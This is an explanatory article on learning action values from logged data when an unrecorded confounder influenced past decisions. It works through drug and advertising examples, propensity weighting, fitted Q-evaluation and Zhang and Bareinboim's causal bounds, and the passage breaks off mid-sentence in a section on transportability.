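# Learning action values from logged data when a hidden cause influenced the actions

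## Why logged outcomes can misstate what an action is worth

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent (a program or any other decision-maker) can learn to act well from the rewards that follow its actions. In the textbook version, the agent learns by trial and error. Because this is a poor way to choose drug doses and an expensive way to choose advertisements, researchers often start from records of decisions others have made. Hospitals have years of records on treatments and outcomes, and advertising platforms have records of billions of ad views and purchases. Learning from such a fixed record is called offline reinforcement learning.

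Whoever made the logged decisions may have acted on information that was not recorded. For example, a doctor might prescribe the stronger of two drugs because a patient looks grey and short of breath, but the log includes only the drug and the outcome. If a learner estimates the drug's value from the outcomes of the patients who received it, the estimate partly reflects how ill those patients were.

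### Bandits, policies and action values

The simplest decision problem in the field is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent pulls one of several arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Nothing carries over between rounds, so an arm's worth is its average reward. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees some features of the current case, such as a patient's age, and can use them to choose an arm.

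In most courses of treatment, today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. The usual model for such sequential problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

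What many methods try to learn is the action value Q(s,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition, which written out is

Q(s,a) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

where R₀ is the immediate reward, R₁ the next one, and so on. An agent with correct action values for the best policy has nothing left to work out: in each state it takes the action with the highest value. In a bandit there is no "afterwards", and Q is just the average reward.

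Logged data are records of situations, actions and rewards from before the learner could choose the actions. The rule that chose those actions is the behaviour policy, which is often no more explicit than a clinician's judgement. The target policy is the rule being evaluated or considered for deployment. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from data collected under the behaviour policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ. Whether the data can be used to determine what would happen under the target policy depends on separate assumptions about how the logged actions were chosen.

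### Seeing an action and setting it

The associational value of an action a, E[Y|a], is the average reward Y among logged cases in which the behaviour policy took a. Anyone with the log can compute it. The interventional value, written E[Y|do(a)] in Judea Pearl's notation, is the average reward if someone set the action to a regardless of what the behaviour policy would have chosen. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the difference as one between seeing and doing. A learner about to deploy a policy needs the interventional value because it will be setting the actions itself.

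An action's average reward in the log can differ from the reward it would earn under a new policy when there is a hidden confounder U, an unrecorded variable that influenced both the logged action and its reward. U and the action are correlated in the log, so knowing that a patient got the drug also gives us information about U. The new policy chooses actions from the recorded features, so after deployment U is related to the action only through those features. U still affects the reward in the same way as before.

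da Costa Cunha and colleagues write both averages as sums over the possible values u of the hidden variable. Leaving out the state:

E[Y|a] = Σ_u E[Y|a,u] P(u|a)

E[Y|do(a)] = Σ_u E[Y|a,u] P(u)

Both lines use the same expected outcomes, E[Y|a,u], but weight them differently. P(u|a) is the distribution of u among cases that received action a, while P(u) is its distribution in the whole population. If a coin flip had chosen the action, the two distributions would match, and so would the values. They also match when an agent gathers its own data, because it cannot act on a variable it does not see. This may be part of why economists are more familiar with the problem than reinforcement learning researchers, who, as Rawat describes them, have traditionally owned the simulator that produced their data.

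### A drug that looks harmful and is not

Suppose half of the patients with some illness are severe cases and half are mild, and doctors can see which is which. They give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and to 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild patients the figures are 90% and 80%. So the drug adds ten percentage points for everybody. For every thousand patients, the counts come out like this:

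| | Got the drug | of whom recovered | Did not get it | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 | 500 | 360 |

If the log doesn't record severity, the learner has only the bottom row. With the drug, 290 out of 500 patients recovered (0.58), and without it, 360 out of 500 did (0.72). By those figures, withholding the drug is the better action.

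If all thousand patients received the drug, half of the severe cases (250) and nine in ten of the mild ones (450) would recover, a recovery rate of 0.70. If none received it, 200 severe and 400 mild patients would recover, a rate of 0.60. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 0.10, but in the log the rate is 0.14 lower for treated patients than for untreated ones. This happens because four-fifths of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with one-fifth of the untreated.

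The doctors in this example get 650 recoveries per thousand patients with their own treatment choices. A learner trained on their records predicts 720 if it takes over and withholds the drug, but doing so gives 600, which is fewer than the doctors get.

The bias can go in either direction. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the case above, in which a drug looks less effective because sicker patients receive it. It also describes the opposite case, in which doctors correctly prescribe a drug only to the patients who stand to benefit most, which can make it look effective for everyone. A rule such as "assume the treatment is better than it looks" would therefore correct some estimates but make others worse.

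### The repair, and what it needs

With severity on record, the repair is easy. Take the average outcome within each severity group, then weight the groups by how common they are in the population rather than among the treated:

E[Y|do(a)] = Σ_u E[Y|a,u] P(u)

This calculation applies the earlier interventional expression and is usually called the adjustment formula. It gives the correct values for both actions: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70 for the drug and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 for no drug. The formula requires some patients in every group to have received each action, since otherwise there would be no outcomes to average.

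The formula also requires the log to record severity. Without that column, the formula still holds but cannot be computed. Adjusting for other recorded variables, such as age, helps only to the extent that they track severity. Nobody can tell from the log that a confounder is missing. Kallus and Zhou call the assumption that none is missing "fundamentally unverifiable", because the data never include how treated patients would have done without treatment, or how untreated patients would have done with it. When the assumption fails, the log generally does not determine the target policy's value.

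### Inverse propensity weighting

Real records have dozens or thousands of features, so averaging within every combination of them is impractical. Inverse propensity weighting avoids this by reweighting the log to resemble one that the target policy might have produced. The propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy takes an action, given the recorded features x.

1. Estimate the propensity e(a|x) from the log, for example with a logistic regression that predicts the action from the features.
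2. For each logged case, take the probability π(a|x) with which the target policy would choose the logged action, and divide it by the propensity. That ratio is the case's weight.
3. Multiply each reward by its weight and average over all n cases.

In symbols, the estimate is V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) Yᵢ / e(aᵢ|xᵢ).

The target policy in this example is "treat everyone", so untreated patients get weight zero. If severity is recorded, a treated severe patient had a propensity of 0.8 and gets weight 1.25. A treated mild patient had a propensity of 0.2 and gets weight 5, to also represent four similar patients who were not treated. The weighted recoveries are 200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 700 per thousand, which is correct. If severity is not recorded, the estimated propensity is 0.5 for everybody, each treated patient gets weight 2, and the estimate is 290 × 2 = 580 per thousand, the same as the earlier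 0.58.

Kallus and Zhou distinguish the nominal propensity, which depends only on the recorded features, from the true propensity, which also depends on how the patient would respond to the action. Assuming that nothing relevant is hidden means assuming that the two are equal, but in this example they differ. Of the 700 patients in a thousand who would recover on the drug, doctors treat 290, about 41%. Of the 300 who would not recover on it, they treat 210, or 70%. The nominal propensity is 50% for every patient. Dividing the 290 recoveries by the true propensity of about 41% would give the correct 700, but no one can estimate that propensity from the log, because it requires knowing how the untreated patients would have responded.

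### Fitted Q-evaluation

For sequential problems the weights from successive steps multiply, and over a long course of treatment a handful of cases can come to dominate the estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights. It fits the action values of a fixed target policy by repeated regression, and it rests on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

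Q(s,a) = E[ R + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) | s, a ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there.

1. Start from a guess, usually that Q is zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, compute a regression target: the observed reward plus γ times the current guess for the next state, averaged over the actions the target policy would take there.
3. Fit a model, often a neural network, that predicts these targets from s and a. The fitted model is the new guess.
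4. Go back to step 2 until the guess stops moving. Then average it over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

How the logged actions came about matters in step 3, even though no propensity appears anywhere. A regression on s and a recovers the average among logged cases in which the behaviour policy took a in s. This associational value equals the interventional value only if the state includes everything that influenced both the action and what followed. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give a causal version of the Bellman equation, in which the rewards and next states are those that follow do(a) rather than a.

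Repeated decisions also compound the error. Suppose the drug decision recurs at every visit, with a fresh, unrecorded severity each time, and γ is 0.9. For the policy that always treats, FQE gives 0.58 on the first pass and 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.58 = 1.10 on the second, and it eventually settles at 5.8, while the true value is 7.0. For the policy that never treats, FQE settles at 7.2, while the true value is 6.0. In both cases, an error of 0.12 per decision has grown to 1.2. This is still a mild case, because severity affects only the reward. If it also affects the next state, the regression learns the wrong transitions as well.

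### Why more data does not help

Any estimate from a finite log has some error due to chance, called sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. With 500 treated patients, the standard error of the 0.58 estimate is about 0.022, and with 500,000 it is about 0.0007. But as the log grows, the estimate converges to 0.58, while the true value is 0.70. The difference of 0.12 is confounding error, and it stays the same at any sample size. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.62 in the small log and from 0.579 to 0.581 in the large one, so neither contains the true value.

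Bareinboim and colleagues argue that more data, memory and computation will not eventually settle every decision problem. The drug example supports their view very clearly.

Offline reinforcement learning has a standard safeguard against sampling error, usually called pessimism. The learner subtracts from each estimated value a penalty that grows as the number of logged cases falls, for example c/√n(s,a), where n(s,a) counts how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s and c sets how cautious to be. This keeps the learner from choosing an action just because, say, the only four patients who received it happened to do well.

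Penalising rarely logged actions does not correct the confounding in the example. Both actions have 500 cases, so both get the same penalty, and withholding the drug still scores higher than giving it, as it did before the penalty (0.72 against 0.58). To reverse the ranking, the penalty on withholding would have to exceed the penalty on giving by more than 0.14, and the equal counts provide no basis for that difference. With more data, both penalties shrink towards zero. Penalties based on disagreement among several networks have the same problem, because with enough data, networks that learn from the same log will agree on 0.58 for giving the drug. Where doctors seldom used the better action, a penalty on rarity pushes the learner further towards the worse one.

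### How large the error is in practice

Measuring the error caused by confounding requires comparing the observational estimate with the result of a randomised experiment. A well-known example from medicine is hormone replacement therapy, where a trial contradicted an observational study, but advertising offers many more comparisons. In advertising, the action is showing someone an ad, the reward is a purchase, and the obvious hidden cause is that the person was going to buy anyway.

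*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay on paid search ads, the sponsored links next to search results. People who click on these links tend to be planning to buy already, so comparing clicks with sales overstates the ads' effect by including purchases that would have happened without them. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. Ads on brand keywords, shown to people who had typed the company's name in their search, had no measurable short-term benefit.

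The eBay benchmark came from randomising 210 media markets rather than individual people. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) note in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* that this design cannot test methods that adjust for individual characteristics, so a richer log might still have closed the gap. Their own study tests that possibility with 15 US Facebook campaigns from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook randomly assigned every targeted user to a test group, which could see the campaign's ads, or a control group. Whenever a control user would have seen the ad, the platform showed the runner-up from the ad auction instead. Random assignment gives the true effect, which the researchers compared with estimates from matching and regression methods that don't use the randomisation.

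Ads are far from randomly assigned. Heavy users of Facebook see more ads and are also more active elsewhere online. The delivery system favours people it predicts will buy, and the auction does too, through the bids. Even with unusually detailed data on each user, the researchers' estimates of the percentage increase in purchases were off by a factor of three in half of the studies, whichever method they used. Most of the errors were overestimates, but in some campaigns the methods significantly underestimated the effect.

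The researchers also simulated a missing variable just strong enough to make the observational estimate match the experimental one, and compared its explanatory power with that of the recorded variables. For some campaigns, it had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined, so it is unlikely that recording one or two more would have corrected the estimate.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a much larger sequel, analyses 663 Facebook experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. The data include about 7.9 billion user-experiment observations and over 5,000 features per user, among them age, interests, recent ad activity, up to a month of earlier dealings with the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would respond to the ad. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared test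 users who saw the ad with those who did not.

They tried two methods, both using deep networks. Propensity matching sorts users into 100 bands by estimated propensity and compares exposed with unexposed users within each band. Double machine learning combines a propensity model with an outcome model, fitting both on one part of the data and applying them to another. The measure is lift, which is the extra conversions the ads caused among users who saw them, as a percentage of the conversions those users would have made anyway. The medians were as follows.

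| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other late outcomes, then, the better of the two methods put the typical effect at nearly five times its experimental size.

Adjusting for the covariates with double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users in about 80% of cases. Depending on the type of outcome, it removed at least half of the raw error in 52% to 66% of cases and at least four-fifths in 20% to 42%, according to the paper's table (its text has slightly lower figures). In roughly one case in five, the adjustment did worse than no adjustment, despite using five thousand features and a deep network. When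 the experiment found a statistically significant effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental estimate 75% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues think the errors are more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They are probably right, though the evidence is indirect. Errors were also larger in campaigns where most of the test group saw the ad. Those campaigns leave few unexposed users for comparison, which would be a problem even without a hidden cause. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because the median experiment had over 7 million users.

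Facebook's systems decide whether a user sees an ad by running a new auction for each ad slot, using predictions that they keep updating. To correct for how these auctions select users, an analyst would need the inputs to every auction. Ad platforms typically do not keep them, because there are probably billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of data points. A hidden confounder can therefore be a number that the system had when it made the decision but did not store.

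## Learning from an agent that saw more than the log records

*Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) studies hidden confounding with two bandit agents. The source agent sees a context before each round and uses it to choose an arm. The target agent has the same arms but cannot see the context. Before it starts to play, it gets a log of the source agent's choices and rewards.

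Suppose an infection has two strains, 0 and 1, and there are two drugs, also called 0 and 1. A hospital specialist tests every patient for the strain before choosing a drug. A rural clinic has both drugs but no test, so it hopes to learn from the hospital's records which drug is better on average and give that one to everybody.

### When the log includes the context

If the hospital recorded the strain, the clinic can use the adjustment formula with strain in place of severity, even though it cannot test its own patients. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that this gives the interventional value. The method requires that the specialist sometimes gave each drug to patients with each strain, and that the clinic's patients resemble the hospital's.

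*Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) extends this easy version to sequences of decisions. A runtime confounder is a variable that the log includes but the deployed policy cannot use. For example, a hospital might have recorded patients' socioeconomic status, while the law forbids a treatment tool from using it. Most work on confounding in reinforcement learning assumes that the variable is missing from the log too.

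It is tempting to delete the forbidden column before training, since the policy will never see it. Kim and colleagues point out that this common practice creates hidden confounding where there was none. Their method keeps the column for estimation and withholds it only from the policy. Write H for everything on record up to a given step, and Hˣ for the same history without the runtime confounders. Each step then contributes the weight

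π(a|Hˣ) / π_b(a|H)

where π is the target policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The weights multiply over the steps, as in ordinary inverse propensity weighting. Deleting the column would change the denominator to π_b(a|Hˣ), which is generally wrong. The "treat everyone" policy in the earlier drug example already had weights of the correct kind, because the policy ignored severity while the propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 depended on it.

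The full estimator combines these weights with fitted Q-evaluation on the complete history. Its bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensity model and the action-value model, so the bias can stay small even when both models have moderate errors. The estimator relies on three assumptions: the log includes everything that influenced both the actions and what followed, the recorded outcomes are those that the recorded actions would produce, and the behaviour policy gave every action at least some minimum probability in every situation.

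Even a perfect estimator cannot supply information that the policy lacks at deployment. Kim and colleagues therefore split the learned policy's shortfall into an estimation error, which shrinks as 1/√n, and a fixed gap between the best policy with the withheld variables and the best policy without them. To measure the gap, they learn one policy of each kind on half of the log and compare the two policies' estimated values on the other half.

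The method's test used synthetic data with 20 available variables and 3 withheld ones. As the withheld variables' influence on the logged actions grew, the version that deleted them learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value much more than 5% of the time. The corrected version's results stayed close to those of a learner that could use all 23 variables.

A second test used a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight possible treatments and five time steps. The researchers withheld a cognitive test score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype. The corrected and uncorrected methods learned policies that were about equally good. Letting the policy use the subtype raised its value by 6.05 points, where the reward is the negative of a cognitive test score. None of the other five variables produced a clear gain. Most of the loss in this simulator therefore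 came from not having the subtype at deployment, which correcting the log cannot fix.

### Two models with the same log

Now suppose the hospital did not record the strain, so the clinic's log contains only the drugs and the outcomes. Such a log does not determine each arm's value. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this by constructing two models that produce the same log but have different interventional values.

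In both models, 90% of patients have strain 1, and the specialist always gives the drug whose number matches the strain. In the first model, a matching drug cures 90% of patients and a mismatched one cures 10%. In the second, either drug cures 90% of patients whatever the strain, so the specialist's test doesn't improve the cure rate.

Because the specialist never gives a mismatched drug, the difference between the models never appears in the log. Under either model, the expected log for 100 patients has 90 who received drug 1, of whom 81 recovered, and 10 who received drug 0, of whom 9 recovered. Both drugs have a recovery rate of 0.9 in the log.

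If the clinic gives everyone drug 1, the first model predicts that nine-tenths of its patients will receive a matching drug and one-tenth a mismatched one:

E[Y|do(1)] = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

For drug 0 the proportions are reversed:

E[Y|do(0)] = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logged average, arm 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logged average, arm 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
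| True value, arm 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| True value, arm 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A quantity is identified if every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value. Arm 0's value is 0.18 in one model and 0.90 in the other, so it is not identified. The proof compares whole distributions, so it would hold even for an infinitely long log.

Recording the strain would not help in this example, because the specialist always follows the matching rule and the log would still have no mismatched patients to average over. The easy version needs both a record of the strain and some variation in how the specialist treats each strain.

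### Treating the log as the agent's own experience

A bandit agent usually starts with no information about its arms, so a log could give it a head start. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. In a naive transfer, the agent counts the logged rounds as if it had pulled those arms itself.

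Zhang and Bareinboim simulated this with 500 logged samples, using the first model as the true environment. The agent with the head start did clearly worse than the same algorithm starting from nothing, an outcome known as negative transfer. It initially estimated arm 0's average reward at about 0.9, when the true value is 0.18, and had to play that arm and get low rewards before its estimate came down.

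This error eventually corrects itself, because a bandit agent pulls arms that look good and finds out when they are not. But if the log makes the best arm look bad, the agent may never pull it again, and the loss continues for as long as the agent plays. A later simulation in the same paper, described below, shows this happening.

### Bounds that need no further assumptions

Although the log does not determine an arm's value, it does limit it. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and imagine setting the action to a in every round. In some of those rounds the source agent would have chosen a anyway, and for them the log already gives the average result. In the remaining rounds it chose something else, so nobody has observed what a would have paid. Splitting the value into these two groups gives

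E[Y|do(a)] = P(a) × E[Y|a] + (1 − P(a)) × m

where P(a) is the share of logged rounds in which the source agent chose a, and m is the unknown average that a would have earned in all the other rounds. Since rewards are 0 or 1, m lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the causal bounds:

P(a) E[Y|a] ≤ E[Y|do(a)] ≤ P(a) E[Y|a] + 1 − P(a)

In the two-drug log, the source agent chose arm 0 in 10% of rounds and arm 1 in 90%, and the average reward was 0.9 for both arms.

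- Arm 0: the lower bound is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the upper bound is 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99.
- Arm 1: the lower bound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the upper bound is 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91.

Both models' true values lie inside these intervals, as they must. The width of an interval is 1 − P(a), so the log gives tight bounds for an arm that the source agent nearly always chose and very loose bounds for one it avoided. More data makes the endpoint estimates more precise but does not narrow the interval.

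Zhang and Bareinboim derive the same bounds by sorting rounds into types. With two arms and binary rewards, there are four types: the reward is 1 under neither arm, only under arm 0, only under arm 1, or under both. Each type can occur with either of the source agent's choices, which gives eight unknown proportions. The log determines four sums of two proportions each, and the bounds are the smallest and largest values of each arm consistent with those sums. This derivation also shows that the bounds cannot be tightened without more information, because every value inside an interval matches some set of proportions that fits the log.

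If the clinic has to choose one drug now and stay with it, these bounds show that drug 1 is clearly the safer choice, although drug 0 might still be better. Drug 1 cures at least 81% of patients in every model that fits the log, while drug 0 may cure as few as 9%. Choosing drug 1 would lower the cure rate by at most 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.18 compared with drug 0, while choosing drug 0 could lower it by as much as 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 compared with drug 1.

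That last possibility never goes away. To rule out an arm, its upper bound would have to be below some other arm's lower bound, and bounds of this kind can never satisfy that condition. Take any two different arms, a and b:

1. Arm a's lower bound is P(a) × E[Y|a]. Since the average reward is at most 1, this is at most P(a).
2. Arm b's upper bound is P(b) × E[Y|b] + 1 − P(b), which is at least 1 − P(b).
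3. The rounds in which the source agent did not choose b include all those in which it chose a, so 1 − P(b) is at least P(a).

Arm b's upper bound is therefore at least P(a), and arm a's lower bound is at most P(a). This means a log with a hidden context is never enough to eliminate an arm without an added assumption or measurement. In the two-drug log, for example, the highest lower bound is 0.81, below arm 0's upper bound of 0.99. Zhang and Bareinboim note the same limit for two arms.

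The drug log in the previous section is a less extreme case. Half of the patients got the drug, so both intervals are 0.5 wide. The value of treating everyone lies between 0.29 and 0.79, and the value of treating no one lies between 0.36 and 0.86. The true values, 0.70 and 0.60, are inside these intervals, but the log alone is not enough to tell which is higher.

### B-kl-UCB: capping the optimism

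An agent that can experiment may still benefit from the bounds. Bandit researchers measure an algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Much of this loss comes from trying inferior arms often enough to be sure they are inferior. If the log gives an upper bound on an arm's value, the agent may need to try that arm fewer times.

Zhang and Bareinboim build this idea into kl-UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Such algorithms optimistically estimate each arm's value as the highest average reward still plausible after the pulls so far, then choose the arm with the highest estimate. An arm can have the highest estimate because its results have been good or because it has been pulled too few times to rule out a high average reward.

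To decide what is plausible, kl-UCB uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For binary rewards with averages p and q it is

KL(p,q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If arm a has an observed average of μ̂ after N pulls, its optimistic estimate at round t is the largest μ for which N × KL(μ̂,μ) ≤ log t + 3 log log t. The estimate falls towards the observed average as N grows.

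The new algorithm, B-kl-UCB, takes a lower bound l and an upper bound h for each arm and works as follows.

1. Remove every arm whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
2. Pull each remaining arm once.
3. In each later round, compute every arm's usual optimistic estimate. If it exceeds the arm's upper bound h, use h instead.
4. Pull the arm with the highest capped estimate and record the reward.

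When the bounds come from a hidden-context log, step 1 never removes anything, by the argument above, so any benefit must come from the caps in step 3.

How much an inferior arm costs depends on where its upper bound h falls. Let μ be the arm's true value, μ* the best arm's value, l_max the highest lower bound, and T the number of rounds. Zhang and Bareinboim prove these limits on the expected number of pulls:

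| Position of the inferior arm's upper bound | Limit on its expected pulls |
|---|---|
| Below the highest lower bound: h < l_max | 0 |
| Between that and the best arm's value: l_max ≤ h < μ* | 4 + 4e log log T |
| At or above the best arm's value: h ≥ μ* | log T / KL(μ,μ*), plus a smaller term |

In the middle row, the inferior arm's capped estimate can never reach μ*. The agent therefore pulls that arm only when the best arm's estimate drops below its true value, which happens rarely. In the bottom row, the cap is too high to matter, so the limit is the usual one for kl-UCB. The paper also proves that when h is above μ*, no algorithm that performs reasonably on every such problem can improve on the leading term, log T / KL(μ,μ*).

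The guarantees require the bounds to be correct. The bounds come from a finite log, and if sampling error put the best arm's upper bound below its true value, the agent could neglect that arm. Zhang and Bareinboim estimated the bounds in their simulations from 5,000 logged samples, which keeps this error small. A clinic with only a few dozen records would need to widen the bounds to allow for sampling error.

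### What the simulations found

The main simulations compare B-kl-UCB with ordinary kl-UCB, Thompson sampling, and a bounded Thompson sampling that redraws any value outside an arm's bounds. Each run has two arms and 5,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 200 runs. Besides the hidden-context log, the paper tries two other kinds of log. One includes an instrument, an additional variable that affects the source agent's action. The other comes from a source agent that controlled a different variable than the target agent does.

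| | Hidden context | Hidden context with an instrument | Different variable controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.66 and 0.36 | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| Inferior arm's upper bound | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Regret, B-kl-UCB | 0.47 | 0.00 | 23.70 |
| Regret, kl-UCB | 17.97 | 25.94 | 22.51 |
| Regret, bounded Thompson sampling | 1.14 | 0.00 | 10.05 |
| Regret, Thompson sampling | 8.14 | 10.70 | 10.40 |
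| Regret, naive transfer | about 1,500 | about 800 | about 1,000 |

In the hidden-context simulation, each pull of the inferior arm adds 0.30 to the regret. Dividing each algorithm's regret by 0.30 gives about 60 pulls of that arm in 5,000 rounds for kl-UCB and fewer than two for B-kl-UCB. With an instrument, the bounds were tight enough to remove the inferior arm before the first round. In the third simulation, both arms had the same bounds, so the bounds could not help, and the small differences between the algorithms are probably due to chance.

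The naive agents did far worse than agents with no log. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.30 to regret, so a regret of 1,500 over 5,000 rounds means that they pulled it almost every time. In that log, the better arm had an average reward of 0.1 and the worse one 0.3. Those averages came from thousands of logged rounds, so the naive agents had no reason to try the better arm and never discovered their mistake.

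### When the caps make a difference

These results make the method look more widely useful than it is, because the simulated source agent behaved very strangely. It saw the context and picked the worse arm every time. In one context it chose an arm with a reward of 0.1 over one with 0.5, and in the other it chose 0.3 over 0.9. Its average reward was 0.24 per round, while an agent that ignored the context and always pulled the arm with the higher average reward would have received 0.66.

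A cap cannot help unless the source agent did worse than the best single arm. To see why, rewrite an arm's upper bound as

h = 1 − P(a, Y = 0)

where P(a, Y = 0) is the share of all logged rounds in which the source agent chose a and got no reward. That share is at most the share of all rounds without a reward. Every upper bound is therefore at least as high as the source agent's average reward. If the source agent earned as much as the best single arm would have, all the caps are at or above μ*, and B-kl-UCB has the same guarantee as kl-UCB.

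An expert who uses the context well will normally do at least as well as the best single action. In the first of the two strain models, the specialist cures 90% of patients while the best single drug cures 82%, and arm 0's cap of 0.99 gives the clinic no reason to avoid trying it. The method speeds up learning most when the source agent used its extra information badly, but people are unlikely to study an expert's records for that reason.

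The caps may not improve the guarantee even when the source agent chooses badly. In a second hidden-context problem in the paper's supplement, the source agent again picks the worse arm in both contexts. The inferior arm's cap is 0.58, which is above the better arm's true value of 0.52, so it still has no effect on the guarantee. In the drug example from the previous section, the doctors' 65% recovery rate is below the 70% from treating everyone, but the caps of 0.79 and 0.86 are again too high to affect the guarantee.

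Still, B-kl-UCB has an advantage over naive transfer because the agent does not need to know whether the source agent was competent. If the bounds are correct, the agent benefits from tight ones and keeps the ordinary guarantee even when they are loose.

### The case for exploring less

B-kl-UCB uses the lower bounds only to remove arms, and with a hidden-context log they never remove any. *On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data* argues for making more use of the bounds by making the algorithm less optimistic.

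Optimistic algorithms try to keep every arm's estimate above its true value, but doing this for the best arm alone is enough to keep the agent from abandoning it. If an inferior arm's estimate is too low, the agent pulls that arm less often and earns more reward. The agent doesn't know which arm is best, but it can infer something about the best arm from the bounds.

In the two-drug log, the best arm's value is at least 0.81, the highest of the lower bounds. A binary reward with an average of 0.81 or more has a variance of at most 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a reward with an average of 0.5. The best arm's observed average therefore converges relatively quickly and needs only a narrower margin. The agent can use that margin for every arm, because the arms for which it is too narrow cannot be the best.

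The argument is sound, but under-exploration probably improves only modestly on B-kl-UCB for binary rewards, because the Kullback–Leibler margin already narrows when an arm's observed average is close to 0 or 1. Zhang and Bareinboim's lower limit also applies here, so when an inferior arm's cap is above μ*, exploring less cannot improve the long-run rate without risking failure on some other problem that fits the bounds. Under-exploration helps more when compared with algorithms that use the same wide margin for every arm, and perhaps in short runs. The variance argument also requires the highest lower bound to be above one half, and it was only 0.21 in the hidden-context simulation above.

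### Partial contexts, missing cases and new settings

Real logs often include part of the context. For example, the hospital might have recorded each patient's age but not the strain. The clinic can then compute separate bounds for each age group, with a width equal to the share of that group who received the other drug. These bounds can help it choose different drugs for different ages, although the earlier proof still applies within each group, so they cannot rule out either drug. If the clinic wants one drug for everybody, the separate bounds average to the same interval as before.

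Logs can also leave out whole cases, perhaps because patients who died early never entered the register. This is called selection bias. If the analyst knows what share s of all cases entered the log, splitting the value into observed and unobserved parts still works, with the missing cases added to the unobserved part:

s P(a) E[Y|a] ≤ E[Y|do(a)] ≤ s P(a) E[Y|a] + 1 − s P(a)

If the two-drug log covers only 80% of the hospital's patients, the bounds for drug 1 widen from 0.81–0.91 to about 0.65–0.93. These wider bounds hold no matter how the missing patients differ from the others, but they can't be computed without some idea of s, the share of patients the log covers.

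A change of environment is harder to handle because the bounds describe the population that produced the log and can be wrong for a different one. If the first strain model is true but only half of the clinic's patients have strain 1, drug 1 will cure 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of them, far below the lower bound of 81%.

Several recent papers combine logs from different settings. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) mentions two that help bandit agents learn faster. Gong and Zhang (2025) derive causal bounds from a set of models that could explain the differences between data sources. Park and Lee (2025) combine observational and experimental data from different environments.

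Liao and colleagues aim for exact values, using theory on transportability, the study of when a causal finding from one population applies to another. Their central idea is that two source datasets can each supply part of what the learner needs, even if neither matches the new setting as a whole.

The severity example shows how this works without a hidden confounder. Suppose hospital A has recorded recovery rates by severity that also hold at a new hospital, but A has a different mix of patients. Hospital B has the same mix as the new hospital, with 80% severe cases. Neither hospital's records alone would give the new hospital's overall recovery rates, but combining A's rates with B's mix gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58 with the drug and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48 without it.

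With hidden confounding, hospital A's recovery rates may themselves be biased, so the method needs additional variables to correct them. In the simpler of the two bandit cases, it assumes the following:

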